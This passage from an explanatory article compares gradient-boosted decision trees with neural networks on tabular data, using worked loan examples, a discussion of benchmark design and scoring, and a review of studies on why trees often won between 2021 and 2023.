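# Deep learning versus gradient-boosted trees on tabular data, and what the result means for explaining and trusting deployed models

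## What are the two kinds of model, and what would it mean for one to win?

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns. Each row is a case, such as a borrower, and each column is a feature of that case, such as age, income or postcode. Banks, hospitals, insurers and shops keep most of their records this way. Predicting from a table means estimating one column, the target, for rows where nobody knows it yet. The task is called regression if the target is a number and classification if it is a category, such as fraudulent or genuine.

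The two kinds of model are gradient-boosted decision trees, or boosted trees for short, and neural networks. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, a method that Friedman introduced in *Greedy function approximation* (2001). Neural networks pass a table's columns through layers of weighted sums. For years, boosted trees usually predicted better on tabular data. Since 2025, neural networks pretrained on synthetic tables have overtaken them on the standard benchmarks, though not on every kind of table.

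Both families are easier to follow on a table small enough to work through by hand. In this invented example, a lender has records of three past loans and one new applicant, D.

| Applicant | Age | Income (€ thousand) | Postcode | Missed payments | Share of loan never repaid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 61 | 1012 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 37 | 44 | 3511 | 1 | 20 |
| C | 29 | 28 | 1012 | 4 | 40 |
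| D | 41 | 35 | 9711 | 2 | unknown |

Even here the columns differ in kind. Income and missed payments are quantities on unrelated scales, while a postcode is a label that looks like a number.

### Trees and sums of trees

A decision tree sorts rows into groups by comparing one column at a time with a threshold. All rows in the same final group, called a leaf, get the same prediction. In regression, this is the average target of the training rows in that leaf. A tree with the single split "more than 2.5 missed payments" puts A and B in one leaf, with a prediction of 15, and C in the other, with a prediction of 40. Finding the best tree of a given size is computationally intractable, so the usual algorithm is greedy. It scans every column and threshold, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats this within each resulting group.

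A single deep tree can fit its training rows almost perfectly, but it is unstable. The blog essay *The unreasonable effectiveness of decision trees for tabular data* notes that two slightly different samples of the same data can produce visibly different trees. The remedy is to combine many trees. A random forest averages trees trained separately on resampled rows. Boosting trains trees in sequence, each on the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, a tutorial for XGBoost, one of the main implementations of boosting, points out that both methods produce the same form of model, a sum of trees, and differ only in how they train it.

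On the loan table, the first round of boosting goes like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| First prediction | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| Residual (target minus prediction) | −13.33 | −3.33 | 16.67 |
| Output of the first tree | −8.33 | −8.33 | 16.67 |
| New prediction | 22.5 | 22.5 | 25 |

The algorithm starts by predicting the mean of the targets, which is the constant with the smallest squared error. It then fits a one-split tree to the residuals. Isolating C leaves a squared error of 50 within the leaves, compared with 200 for isolating A, so the tree isolates C. The leaf values are the average residuals in each leaf, −8.33 and 16.67. The algorithm multiplies these values by a learning rate, here 0.1, and adds them to the old predictions. This reduces the total squared error from 466.67 to 387.5.

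The second tree is fitted to the new residuals (−12.5, −2.5 and 15), makes the same cut, and moves the predictions to 21.75, 21.75 and 26.5. The model gives A and B identical predictions for five rounds. By then B's error is almost zero but A's is not, so the sixth tree splits off A instead.

The steps are deliberately small. A learning rate of 1 would bring C to its target in one round, but a model that fits its training rows that quickly also learns their accidental patterns, which is called overfitting. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, sets the rate to 0.1 by default. According to *Ensembles*, scikit-learn's guide to these methods, a tree of depth *h* can capture interactions among up to *h* features. A sum of one-split trees can therefore only add up the separate effects of age, income and missed payments, while trees of depth two can let the effect of a missed payment depend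 on income.

Squared error is one choice of loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For any other smooth loss, each new tree fits the negative gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which changing each row's prediction would lower the loss. With squared error, the negative gradient is the residual, up to a constant factor. In classification the trees still output numbers, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−F) turns their sum F into a probability.

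XGBoost refines the leaf values too. The best value for a leaf is −G/(H + λ), where G and H are the sums of the loss's first and second derivatives over the rows in the leaf, and λ is a penalty on large values. With λ at zero, the formula returns the average residuals of the worked example. With λ at 1, C's leaf shrinks from 16.67 to 11.11 and the leaf holding A and B from −8.33 to −6.67, so the penalty has the largest effect on the leaf with the fewest rows. A second penalty, γ, applies to each extra leaf, so a split that gains less than γ is not worth making. The other two main implementations, LightGBM and CatBoost, differ mainly in how they grow each tree. LightGBM always splits the leaf where a split gains the most, whereas CatBoost applies the same split to every group at a given depth.

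In the loan table, the split "income below 36" isolates C exactly as well as the split on missed payments, which will matter for explanations. The three training rows give no reason to prefer either split, but the choice changes the prediction for D. After one round, a tree that splits on missed payments predicts 22.5 for D, and one that splits on income predicts 25.

### Neural networks

The basic neural network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

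Suppose one unit computes 0.5 × missed payments − 0.02 × income. The sums for A, B and C are −1.22, −0.38 and 1.44, so the unit outputs 0, 0 and 1.44. If the network's prediction is 20 + 10 × that output, it predicts 20, 20 and 34.4. A practical MLP has hundreds of such units in several layers. Its input columns should be on similar scales, since income in euros would otherwise outweigh a count of missed payments, and each postcode has to become a set of numbers, such as a zero-or-one column for every district.

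Training starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, only C affects the update to the weight of 10, because the unit outputs zero for A and B. C's prediction is 5.6 too low, so the derivative of the squared error is −2 × 5.6 × 1.44, or about −16.1. A step size of 0.01 raises the weight to 10.16 and C's prediction to 34.6. Real training repeats this many thousands of times.

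Boosting and gradient descent are similar in that both reduce a loss step by step. Boosting adds trees without changing the earlier ones, while gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the same set of weights in an MLP. But a tree's prediction jumps at a threshold and is flat on either side, whereas an MLP's output changes continuously and can only approximate a jump with a steep slope.

Many newer networks for tables are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer represents each item of its input, such as a cell or a whole row, as a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, scores how relevant every other item is to a given item, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and updates the item with the weighted average of the others. Layers of attention alternate with small MLPs. If the items are rows, such a network can take D as input, along with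 A, B and C and their known outcomes, and predict D's outcome without changing its learned weights. This is in-context learning, and networks pretrained to do it on many other tables are called tabular foundation models. An MLP trained from scratch on the lender's own records is a single-table network.

### A fair test

Researchers split a dataset into three parts because a model can memorise its training rows and still predict new ones poorly. They fit the trees or weights on the training data. They then use the validation data to compare settings that training does not determine, such as the learning rate, the depth of the trees or the number of layers. This search for good settings is called tuning. They use the test data only at the end, to score the model.

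How much tuning is enough is a matter of judgement. McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, tried at most 30 settings of each method on each split of the data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, a benchmark with a continuously updated leaderboard, tried 201 settings for most methods. They also replaced the single validation set with eight-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into eight parts and validated on each part in turn, using a model trained on the other seven. When they repeated the comparison with a single validation set, every model performed worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of models that already had some averaging built in.

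This kind of averaging is called ensembling. A boosted-tree model is already an ensemble of trees, but one can also average several finished models, or several configurations of the same model. Doing so can change which model wins. On the 2025 TabArena leaderboard, CatBoost scored higher than RealMLP, a carefully designed MLP, both with default settings (1432 against 1246) and after tuning (1475 against 1349). When Erickson and colleagues averaged several tuned configurations of each, RealMLP led by 1569 to 1489. The same experiment could therefore favor either family, depending on how much computation the user was willing to use.

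The way test rows are chosen matters just as much, and the right choice depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced the BeyondArena benchmark, gives the example of two people with the same file of transactions. One investigates past fraud. The transactions under investigation come from the same historical pool as the training rows, so a random split is a fair test. A temporal split, in which every test row is later than the training data, would understate the model's performance. The other person wants to block fraudulent transactions as they happen, and needs a temporal split. A random split would overstate the model's performance, because the model could use patterns from a period that, in use, would still be in the future.

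Tasks that suit a random split are called IID, for "independent and identically distributed", though the rows need only be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. A grouped split keeps all rows from one hospital, customer or country on the same side of the split, so it tests the model on groups absent from training. The lender would want to use a grouped split before opening branches in a new region. Using the wrong split can change how the models rank. On two grouped datasets, *Beyond IID* compared the ranking of models under a random split with their ranking under a grouped split. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.49 and 0.60.

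### Keeping score

A benchmark measures each model's error on each dataset. For regression, this is usually the root mean squared error, the typical size of a prediction error. For yes-or-no targets, it is often one minus the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Errors on different datasets can be in different units, such as euros and degrees, so the benchmark needs a rule for combining them, and different rules can produce different winners.

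Suppose three models compete on three datasets with these invented errors:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| Model Q | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| Model R | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

P beats Q twice by a hair and loses once by a lot. The common measures split on which of them is better:

| Measure | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | P |
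| Win rate of P against Q | 67% | 33% | P |
| Normalised score, best = 1, worst = 0 | 0.73 | 0.99 | Q |
| Normalised score, best = 1, median = 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | P |
| Improvability (lower is better) | 14.8% | 0.7% | Q |

Average rank and win rate ignore margins. So does Elo, a rating borrowed from chess that benchmarks compute from pairwise wins. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that model 1 wins on a dataset is 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)). A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss, or a 91% win rate. P beat Q on two datasets out of three, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, and the lead would be the same if P's one defeat had been ten times worse. *RamanBench* (2026), a benchmark on spectroscopy data, lists this as a limitation of Elo and reports that reviewers of TabArena raised it too. Erickson and colleagues responded by adding a metric called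 improvability. For each dataset, it measures the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the given model's, and it then averages these percentages over all datasets.

A normalised score rescales the errors on each dataset so that the best model gets 1. Conventions differ on which model gets 0, and in the example that choice determines the winner. McElfresh and colleagues gave 0 to the worst model. TabArena gives 0 to the median model and every model below it. With only three models, the runner-up is the median, so Q gets 0 when it loses by a thousandth. With dozens of models, the median is usually well behind the leaders, and the distortion is much milder.

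Published results contain similar but less stark reversals. In the comparison by McElfresh and colleagues, the network ResNet had a better average rank than the transformer FT-Transformer (7.65 against 8.14) but a slightly lower normalised accuracy (0.75 against 0.76). On the 2025 TabArena leaderboard, the ensembled RealMLP came first by Elo although it was the outright best on only one of 51 datasets. TabPFNv2, an early tabular foundation model, was the best on 11 but came eleventh, partly because it could run on only 33 of the datasets and the leaderboard used the results of an untuned random forest for the rest.

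Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, tested how much the choice of measure can affect a ranking by adding hypothetical models to TabArena. A model that placed sixth on every dataset could still finish first by Elo and by average rank. Another placed first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, and it missed the top ten on four of the five main measures. Among the real models, the measures mostly agreed, and Elo, average rank and win rate produced nearly the same order. A large lead on a leaderboard is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of measure, but a small one may. Tschalzev and colleagues argue that all the measures mainly reward consistency. That suits someone who needs a dependable default, but the lender has only one table, and the model that is best on average may not be the best on it.

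All of these measures score only predictions, but a lender who turns D down may also have to say why. The contest matters for trust because the more accurate model may be harder to explain. Trees have long had a reputation for being easier to explain. Friedman's abstract described boosted regression trees as "interpretable", and *The unreasonable effectiveness of decision trees for tabular data* lists explainability rules in finance and healthcare among the reasons firms stay with trees. If they deserve that reputation, a lender who switches to a more accurate network will find its decisions harder to explain. But even the six-tree model of the loan table is tedious to follow by hand, and a boosted model with a thousand trees is much harder to follow.

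## Why did the benchmarks of 2021 to 2023 favour boosted trees?

Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups compared neural networks with boosted trees on collections of public tables, and most found that the trees predicted better. Those results are now dated, because almost every network tested was a single-table network, and the one pretrained network was an early version that in practice could learn from only about 3,000 rows. The studies still matter because they are the evidence behind the trees' reputation. They also disagreed, largely because they chose different datasets and tuned the networks differently.

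### Networks on their home datasets

The debate began around 2020, when researchers published a series of networks designed for tables and reported that they beat boosted trees. Two of the best known were TabNet, by Arik and Pfister, and NODE, by Popov, Morozov and Babenko. TabNet processes a row in several steps. At each step it uses attention to select a few columns, so different rows can use different columns. NODE imitates an ensemble of trees but replaces their hard splits with smooth ones so that gradient descent can train it. Gradient descent cannot train an ordinary tree, because a row either passes a threshold or does not, and a tiny shift of the threshold usually leaves the predictions unchanged.

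Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, checked whether such wins carried over to other datasets. They took three datasets each from the papers on TabNet, NODE and a third network, DNF-Net, which learns smooth versions of "and" and "or" rules. They added two datasets that none of these papers had used, and a fourth network, a 1D-CNN that had done well in a competition. Every model got 1,000 steps of automated tuning on every dataset. On the nine borrowed datasets, the errors were as follows (lower is better, and the units differ between rows):

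| Dataset | Source paper | Source paper's own network | XGBoost | Best of the other three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossmann | TabNet | 485.12 | 490.18 | 488.59 |
| CoverType | TabNet | 3.01 | 3.13 | 3.51 |
| Higgs | TabNet | 21.14 | 21.62 | 21.19 |
| Gas | DNF-Net | 1.44 | 2.18 | 1.79 |
| Eye | DNF-Net | 68.38 | 56.07 | 67.13 |
| Gesture | DNF-Net | 86.98 | 80.64 | 92.12 |
| Year | NODE | 76.39 | 77.98 | 78.94 |
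| MSLR | NODE | 55.72 | 55.43 | 55.97 |
| Epsilon | NODE | 10.39 | 11.12 | 11.08 |

The networks beat XGBoost on six of the nine datasets from their own papers, although the leads on CoverType and Higgs are small enough to be noise. The abstract's claim that XGBoost did better even on these datasets is therefore too strong. XGBoost did beat all four networks on both datasets that none of those papers had used. Averaged over the datasets that were new to each model, XGBoost's error was 3.3% above the best result, compared with 7.6% for the 1D-CNN, 10.5% for TabNet, 12.0% for DNF-Net and 14.2% for NODE.

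Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suggested two reasons why the networks did better on the datasets from their own papers than on others. Researchers may have chosen to report datasets on which their network did well, or they may have tuned it harder on those datasets. Errors in reproducing the networks were not the reason, since each one matched its published results on its original datasets. A win in the paper that introduces a network is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on other data. XGBoost was also easier to use. It trained more than ten times faster than the networks and, on the one dataset for which the study plotted the search, reached good settings in fewer steps. Averaging the predictions of XGBoost and the four networks gave the best overall results, with an average error 2.3% above that of the best model for each dataset.

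### Plain networks with better tuning

Older network designs might do as well as the new ones if properly tuned. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks on 11 datasets under one protocol. One was a ResNet, a design from image recognition that resembles an MLP, except that each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The ResNet had an average rank of 3.3, ahead of NODE at 3.9, a plain MLP at 4.8 and TabNet, which came last, at 7.5. Only the FT-Transformer, a transformer whose items are the cells of a single row, did better, at 1.8. The same paper introduced the FT-Transformer, so the caution about home datasets applies here too.

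For the comparison with boosted trees, which are already ensembles, Gorishniy and colleagues averaged five trained copies of each model. After tuning, the networks won on seven datasets and the trees on four. But they wrote that their benchmark was "slightly biased towards 'DL-friendly' problems" (DL is deep learning). One dataset consisted of image data with 1,000 classes, on which boosted trees trained too slowly to tune. Only one of the 11 datasets had any categorical columns.

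An experiment with artificial data shows how much such a bias can matter. The inputs were random, and the target was a weighted mix of the average of 30 random decision trees and the output of a random MLP. When the target came entirely from the MLP, the ResNet and the FT-Transformer both beat CatBoost. As the trees' share grew, the ResNet fell well behind, while the FT-Transformer stayed competitive. Whether a benchmark favours a ResNet or boosted trees therefore depends on whether its datasets behave more like the MLP's output or the decision trees'.

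Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, went further and reported an outright win for plain MLPs. They fixed the network at nine layers of 512 units and focused on regularisation, the use of techniques that restrain overfitting. For each dataset, an automated search decided which of 13 techniques to combine and how strongly to apply them. These included dropout, which switches off random units during training, weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and snapshot ensembling, which averages copies of the network saved at several points in training.

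The search could take up to four days per dataset, and XGBoost got the same budget. On 40 classification datasets, the MLP won 26 times, lost 12 times and tied twice. Most of this lead appeared within half an hour of tuning. After 15 minutes, the MLP led XGBoost by 21 wins to 17, which was not significant, but after half an hour it led by 25 to 13. These counts don't show the size of the margins, some of which were odd. On one dataset XGBoost scored 99% and the MLP 68%, but scikit-learn's version of boosting scored only 69%, so the MLP's loss there is weak evidence about trees in general.

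Kadra and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested regression, strongly imbalanced classes, or tables with fewer than about 450 rows or more than about 416,000. The choice of datasets turned out to be more contested than these limits.

### Forty-five typical tables

By 2022 the field had a dozen or so claims but no agreed set of datasets to test them on. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tried to supply one in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* They set rules for what counts as a tabular problem and collected 45 datasets that met them. The columns had to measure different kinds of thing, which ruled out images and sensor signals. Each dataset needed at least four features, at least 3,000 rows, and at least ten rows per feature. The rows could not form a time series, and the data had to come from the real world or from a simulation of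 practical use.

Two further rules removed datasets that could not separate the models fairly. The first removed datasets that were too easy, meaning that a simple model came within 5% of both an untuned ResNet and an untuned boosted-tree model. The second removed datasets whose features determined the target exactly, as the board position does in many datasets about games.

That last rule matters for the MLP results of Kadra and colleagues because some of their largest wins over XGBoost came on games, such as Jungle Chess (97% against 87%) and Connect Four (80% against 72%). Another came on images of handwritten Devanagari characters (98% against 93%). Grinsztajn and colleagues themselves made the point about games. They also conceded that their results might not hold if the search included more regularisation techniques, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other.

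They compared random forests and two versions of boosted trees with four networks: an MLP, a ResNet, the FT-Transformer and SAINT, a transformer that also lets rows attend to one another. They ran about 400 random trials of each model's settings on each dataset. To see how the result depended on the amount of tuning, they took the first *n* trials, picked the one with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They repeated this for every *n* up to the full search and for 15 random orderings of the trials.

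The trees led at every budget, and hundreds of trials did not close the gap. Counting hours instead of trials widened it, even though the networks ran on graphics processors and the trees on ordinary ones. The lead was smaller on tables with only numerical columns, but most of it remained, so categorical columns cannot be the main reason for it. (By altering the datasets, they traced part of the gap to irregular targets and uninformative columns.)

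The clearest result of the period in favour of trees, from Grinsztajn and colleagues, covers a narrower range of tables than the headline suggests. To keep the tasks comparable, they cut training sets to 10,000 rows. They removed missing values by dropping columns with many gaps, then any rows that still had one. They reduced every classification task to two classes of equal size, and dropped categorical columns with more than 20 distinct values and numerical columns with fewer than ten.

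This treatment would have removed the postcode column from the lender's records, since a country has far more than 20 postcodes. It would also have removed the count of missed payments if no applicant had missed more than eight. If the target were whether a borrower defaulted, it would have cut the repaid loans to the same number as the defaults. The final version of the study, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, added the word "typical" to the title and listed small tables, very large tables, missing data and categories with many values as future work.

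It is hard to say which side these exclusions helped. Leaving out images and games probably helped the trees, since the MLPs did well on them. Leaving out tables with fewer than 3,000 rows probably also helped the trees, as the 2023 results suggest. Balancing the classes may have helped the networks.

The design also favoured trees because it tested each network alone, without the averaging that Gorishniy's group had used and that later put RealMLP ahead of CatBoost on the TabArena leaderboard. The trees' lead in 2022 applied to someone who planned to train one model of each kind, but it did not show what networks could do with averaging and a larger computing budget.

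### Nineteen algorithms on 176 datasets

The largest study of the period, by McElfresh and colleagues, took the opposite approach to selection and included nearly any classification dataset that earlier papers had used. This gave 176 datasets, from 32 rows to about a million. The researchers ran 19 algorithms on them: three kinds of boosted trees, 11 networks and five simpler baselines such as logistic regression. They tried up to 30 settings per algorithm on ten different splits of each dataset, training more than half a million models in total.

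One of the networks was the first TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Its cost rose with the square of the number of rows, so on larger datasets they gave it a random sample of 3,000. Some algorithms ran out of time or memory on many datasets, and the main table therefore covers only 98 of them. These are the results for about half of the algorithms, ordered by mean rank in accuracy:

| Algorithm | Mean rank, 98 datasets | Mean rank, 57 datasets of up to 1,250 rows | Median training time per 1,000 rows, 98 datasets (seconds) |
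|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.50 | 5.37 | 2.08 |
| TabPFN | 5.89 | 4.88 | 0.01 |
| XGBoost | 6.87 | 8.30 | 0.37 |
| ResNet | 7.65 | 6.75 | 9.34 |
| SAINT | 7.90 | 7.67 | 146.16 |
| NODE | 7.90 | 8.35 | 117.04 |
| FT-Transformer | 8.14 | 7.93 | 18.40 |
| Random forest | 8.26 | 7.65 | 0.24 |
| LightGBM | 8.46 | 10.00 | 0.34 |
| Logistic regression | 12.18 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| TabNet | 12.69 | 14.54 | 29.90 |

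CatBoost ranked first, but LightGBM, also a boosted-tree method, ranked behind four single-table networks and a random forest. On the small datasets, which the 2022 benchmark had left out, XGBoost fell behind the ResNet, and TabPFN ranked first. TabNet, a claimed winner at the start of the period, ranked below logistic regression.

A mean rank of 5.50 out of 19 is also modest for a winner. Eighteen of the algorithms came first on at least one dataset, and 13 came last on at least one. For example, a ResNet came first and CatBoost third on a German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants, while CatBoost won on a dataset of 690 credit approvals. A lender could not have worked out either result from the average ranks.

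### Which tables favoured the trees

McElfresh and colleagues therefore looked for metafeatures, measured properties of a dataset, that went with a win for one family. They computed hundreds of them and correlated them with the difference in performance. Trees did comparatively better on larger datasets, on datasets with many rows per feature, and on datasets they called irregular. They summed up irregularity in a single score, after putting each of the five ingredients on a common scale:

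irregularity = −0.33 × smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix
+ 0.23 × skewness of the features' standard deviations
+ 0.22 × skewness of the features' ranges
+ 0.21 × interquartile range of the features' harmonic means
+ 0.21 × standard deviation of the features' kurtosis

Skewness measures lopsidedness, and kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values. The last four ingredients are large when the columns differ greatly, for instance when a few have enormous ranges and the rest have small ones, or when only some have heavy tails. The smallest eigenvalue is close to zero when a column barely varies or is nearly a weighted sum of other columns. Its weight is negative, so a low value makes the table count as more irregular.

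In pairwise comparisons, CatBoost and XGBoost both beat the ResNet and SAINT on datasets with skewed, heavy-tailed or high-variance features. Income is one example, with many moderate values and a few huge ones. Each split in a tree depends only on whether an income is above a threshold, not on how far above it is. A network multiplies the income by a weight, so extreme values can distort what it learns unless someone transforms the column first.

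The score is only a rough guide. Four of its five components change if someone records income in euros instead of thousands of euros, even though the prediction problem is no easier or harder. The score is better read as a sign of messy tables than as a cause of differences in performance. Single metafeatures were also weak predictors of LightGBM's relative performance. The strongest, the number of rows, had a correlation of about 0.3 in absolute value, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation between datasets.

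The finding on size is also hard to reconcile with the earlier benchmark. When Grinsztajn and colleagues raised the training sets from 10,000 rows to 50,000, on the few datasets that were large enough, the gap between trees and networks narrowed in most cases. However, they added rows to the same tables, whereas McElfresh and colleagues compared large tables with different, smaller ones. More rows may well help a network catch up on a given table, even if the large public tables suit trees for other reasons. The later study's two-hour limit for training and evaluating each setting may also have hurt slow networks most on large datasets.

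### Was the debate overemphasised?

McElfresh and colleagues concluded that the contest between networks and boosted trees was "overemphasized". Their main evidence compared the benefit of choosing the better family with the benefit of tuning a single model. They measured the first as the gap between the best network and the best boosted-tree model when several algorithms from each family ran with default settings. They measured the second as the improvement from tuning CatBoost lightly, with 30 random settings. On about a third of the datasets, the improvement from tuning was at least as large as the gap between the families.

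Near-ties were also common. A family counted as high-performing on a dataset if one of its algorithms had a normalised accuracy of at least 0.99. By that standard, boosted trees, networks and even the simple baselines did well on similar numbers of datasets, with a slight edge for the trees. At a threshold of 0.9999, boosted trees were the only high-performing family on most datasets. So the trees were often the best, but by margins that few users would notice.

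The same study nevertheless found that boosted trees beat networks on average. Some of its evidence that the choice between the two families matters little also favours trees, because a user who tunes CatBoost instead of comparing the families has already chosen trees. For the other two thirds of the datasets, the gap between the families was larger than the gain from tuning. Trees also led where the choice of algorithm matters most. McElfresh and colleagues released TabZilla, a collection of the 36 hardest datasets, on most of which simple baselines did badly or only a few algorithms did well. They added datasets on which boosted trees had done poorly, because the other criteria had selected mostly tree wins. Even so, a boosted-tree model came first on 23 of the 36, including all four with more than 100,000 rows.

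"Overemphasized" is fair for the typical dataset, where a careful user of either family would have got similar results. It is less fair as advice, because someone with a new table and no other information had good reason to begin with boosted trees, which were a little more accurate on average and much quicker to train. The study recommended trying simple baselines first, then tuning CatBoost lightly, and only then turning to networks.

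McElfresh and colleagues also left the most successful network, TabPFN, out of their comparison of the two families because it worked so differently from the rest. When they ranked the algorithms by log loss, which scores the predicted probabilities and produces fewer ties than accuracy, TabPFN came first across the 98 datasets, with a statistically significant lead over every other algorithm, including CatBoost. It did this with at most 3,000 training rows from each dataset.

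## What is it about tables that suits trees?

A training table alone never determines what to predict for a new row. In the loan table, B missed one payment and left 20% of the loan unpaid, while C missed four and left 40% unpaid. Nobody with a known outcome missed two or three. A tree that splits at 2.5 missed payments predicts 20% for two and 40% for three, whereas a straight line between B and C gives about 27% and 33%. Both fit B and C exactly. A method's inductive bias is its built-in tendency toward one kind of answer over another when the data fit both. No bias is best for every problem, so trees can only have had a general advantage if real tables tend to share traits that suit them.

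Grinsztajn and colleagues looked for those traits by experiment. Trees had outperformed networks on their benchmark, so they altered its datasets in ways that should help or harm a method with a particular bias, then checked whether the gap grew or shrank. They used only classification tasks with numerical columns and at most 10,000 training rows, so the results cover a narrower range of tables than the full benchmark.

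### Jagged targets

The first alteration smoothed the training outcomes. Grinsztajn and colleagues replaced each training row's outcome with a weighted average of the outcomes of all training rows, in which nearby rows counted most:

smoothed outcome of row i = Σⱼ K(i, j) × yⱼ / Σⱼ K(i, j), where K(i, j) = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

Here d is the distance between rows i and j, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the columns, and ℓ is a length scale that sets how far the smoothing reaches. A row one length scale away has a weight of 0.61, a row two away 0.14 and a row three away 0.01. The experiment left the test outcomes unchanged. This kind of smoothing works badly in many dimensions, so the experiment kept only the five most important columns of each dataset.

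Smoothing the training outcomes over even a short length scale markedly lowered the accuracy of the tree-based models but barely affected the networks. If the fine detail it removed had been only noise, the trees' accuracy on the unaltered test rows would have stayed the same or improved. Their accuracy fell, so some of the detail was real, and the networks had evidently made little use of it.

The *electricity* dataset gives an example of this detail. Using only the two most important columns and default settings, a random forest reached a test accuracy of 85% and an MLP 80%. The forest had cut the date column into many thin slices with different predictions, while the MLP drew a much smoother boundary. Grinsztajn and colleagues found it hard, though not impossible, to find settings that let an MLP learn such patterns. But thin slices of past dates are useful when the test rows fall between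 the training rows in time, as they do under a random split. They would probably help much less under a temporal split.

Researchers partly understand why networks smooth over such detail. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles over the interval and the fastest 50. The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. When they nudged the trained weights at random, the fit to the fast waves deteriorated first. Part of their explanation is that the size of a network's weights limits how steep its output can be, and training increases the weights only gradually.

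A sudden jump, such as one at 2.5 missed payments, is a sum of waves of all frequencies. A network learns the low frequencies first, so it learns the general rise well before the sharp edge, while a tree makes the jump with a single split.

This bias can also be useful. In a second set of experiments, Rahaman and colleagues added noise to the training targets for images of handwritten digits. Rapidly varying noise did little harm to the best validation score, because the network learned the true pattern first and training could stop before it fit the noise. Slowly varying noise did more harm. Whether a preference for smooth functions helps on a table therefore depends on whether the rapid variation in the target is signal or noise.

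*An Inductive Bias for Tabular Deep Learning* supports the view that it is often signal. Its spectral analysis, which breaks functions into waves much as Rahaman and colleagues did, found that the functions behind tabular datasets are often highly irregular. (This is a property of the target, unlike the irregularity score of McElfresh and colleagues, which describes the columns.)

Later evidence is less favourable to trees. *MultiTab* (2025), a benchmark that groups datasets by their properties, compared models on tables with regular and irregular targets. The plain MLP lost the most on irregular targets, as expected, but XGBoost also had one of the largest drops. Networks that compare a row with similar training rows lost less. One of them, ModernNCA, had the best average in both groups, although its lead over boosted trees was not statistically significant. The two groups contain different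 tables, which may differ in other ways, so the comparison is looser than one that smooths the outcomes of a single table. The result still counts against the idea that trees handle any irregular target well. A tree needs enough training rows on both sides of a jump to find it, and a target with many jumps leaves few rows around each one.

The smoothing experiment also left out regression, where smoothness may be less of a handicap. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) tested models that add up smooth curves, such as polynomials and bell-shaped functions. Their accuracy was competitive with that of tree ensembles across the benchmark, though one of them was sensitive to targets that are not continuous. The claim that real targets are jagged therefore holds for many classification tables of moderate size, but it is much less secure for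 tables in general.

### Columns that carry nothing

Companies rarely collect columns with one prediction in mind. *The unreasonable effectiveness of decision trees for tabular data* describes a typical telecom table for predicting which customers will leave. It has around a hundred columns, and perhaps ten of them hold most of the signal.

Grinsztajn and colleagues found something similar in their datasets. They ranked the columns by importance with a random forest and removed the least important first. A boosted-tree model lost little accuracy even with half the columns gone. A model trained only on the removed columns did poorly, so most of them were uninformative rather than duplicates of better columns.

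Removing the uninformative columns narrowed the gap between the MLP-like ResNet and the tree-based models, while adding columns of random numbers widened it. The FT-Transformer, which processes each column separately before combining them, behaved more like the tree-based models. A tree-based model had chosen which columns to remove, which may have biased the removal test. The addition test avoids this problem because the new columns were unrelated to the target.

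*Back to the Roots* (Finke, Hein and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect of the same kind in particle physics. It compared boosted trees with an MLP on simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The task was to find 772 signal events, from a hypothetical new particle, among about 120,000 ordinary background events. The training labels recorded only whether an event came from the sample that contained the new particle or from a comparison sample without it. The score was the share of signal events kept, divided by the square root of the share of background events kept. Random selection scores at most 1.

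With four physical measurements as columns, the boosted trees reached a peak score of 15 and the network did somewhat worse. Adding five columns of random noise cut the network's peak to below 4, while the boosted trees still did clearly better than chance with 50 noise columns. Adding real measurements, in the form of further ratios describing the shape of the particle jets, also sharply reduced the network's performance, but it improved that of the trees.

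The effect was so large partly because the task was hard. When the labels did mark the signal events, the network and the boosted trees performed equally well on the four original columns. With ten noise columns, a random forest and AdaBoost, an older boosting method, also lost much of their performance, while the histogram-based boosted trees kept most of theirs. A tree ignores a useless column only when another column gives a better split. If the signal is weak, a column of random numbers will sometimes give the best split by chance.

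### Rotating the table

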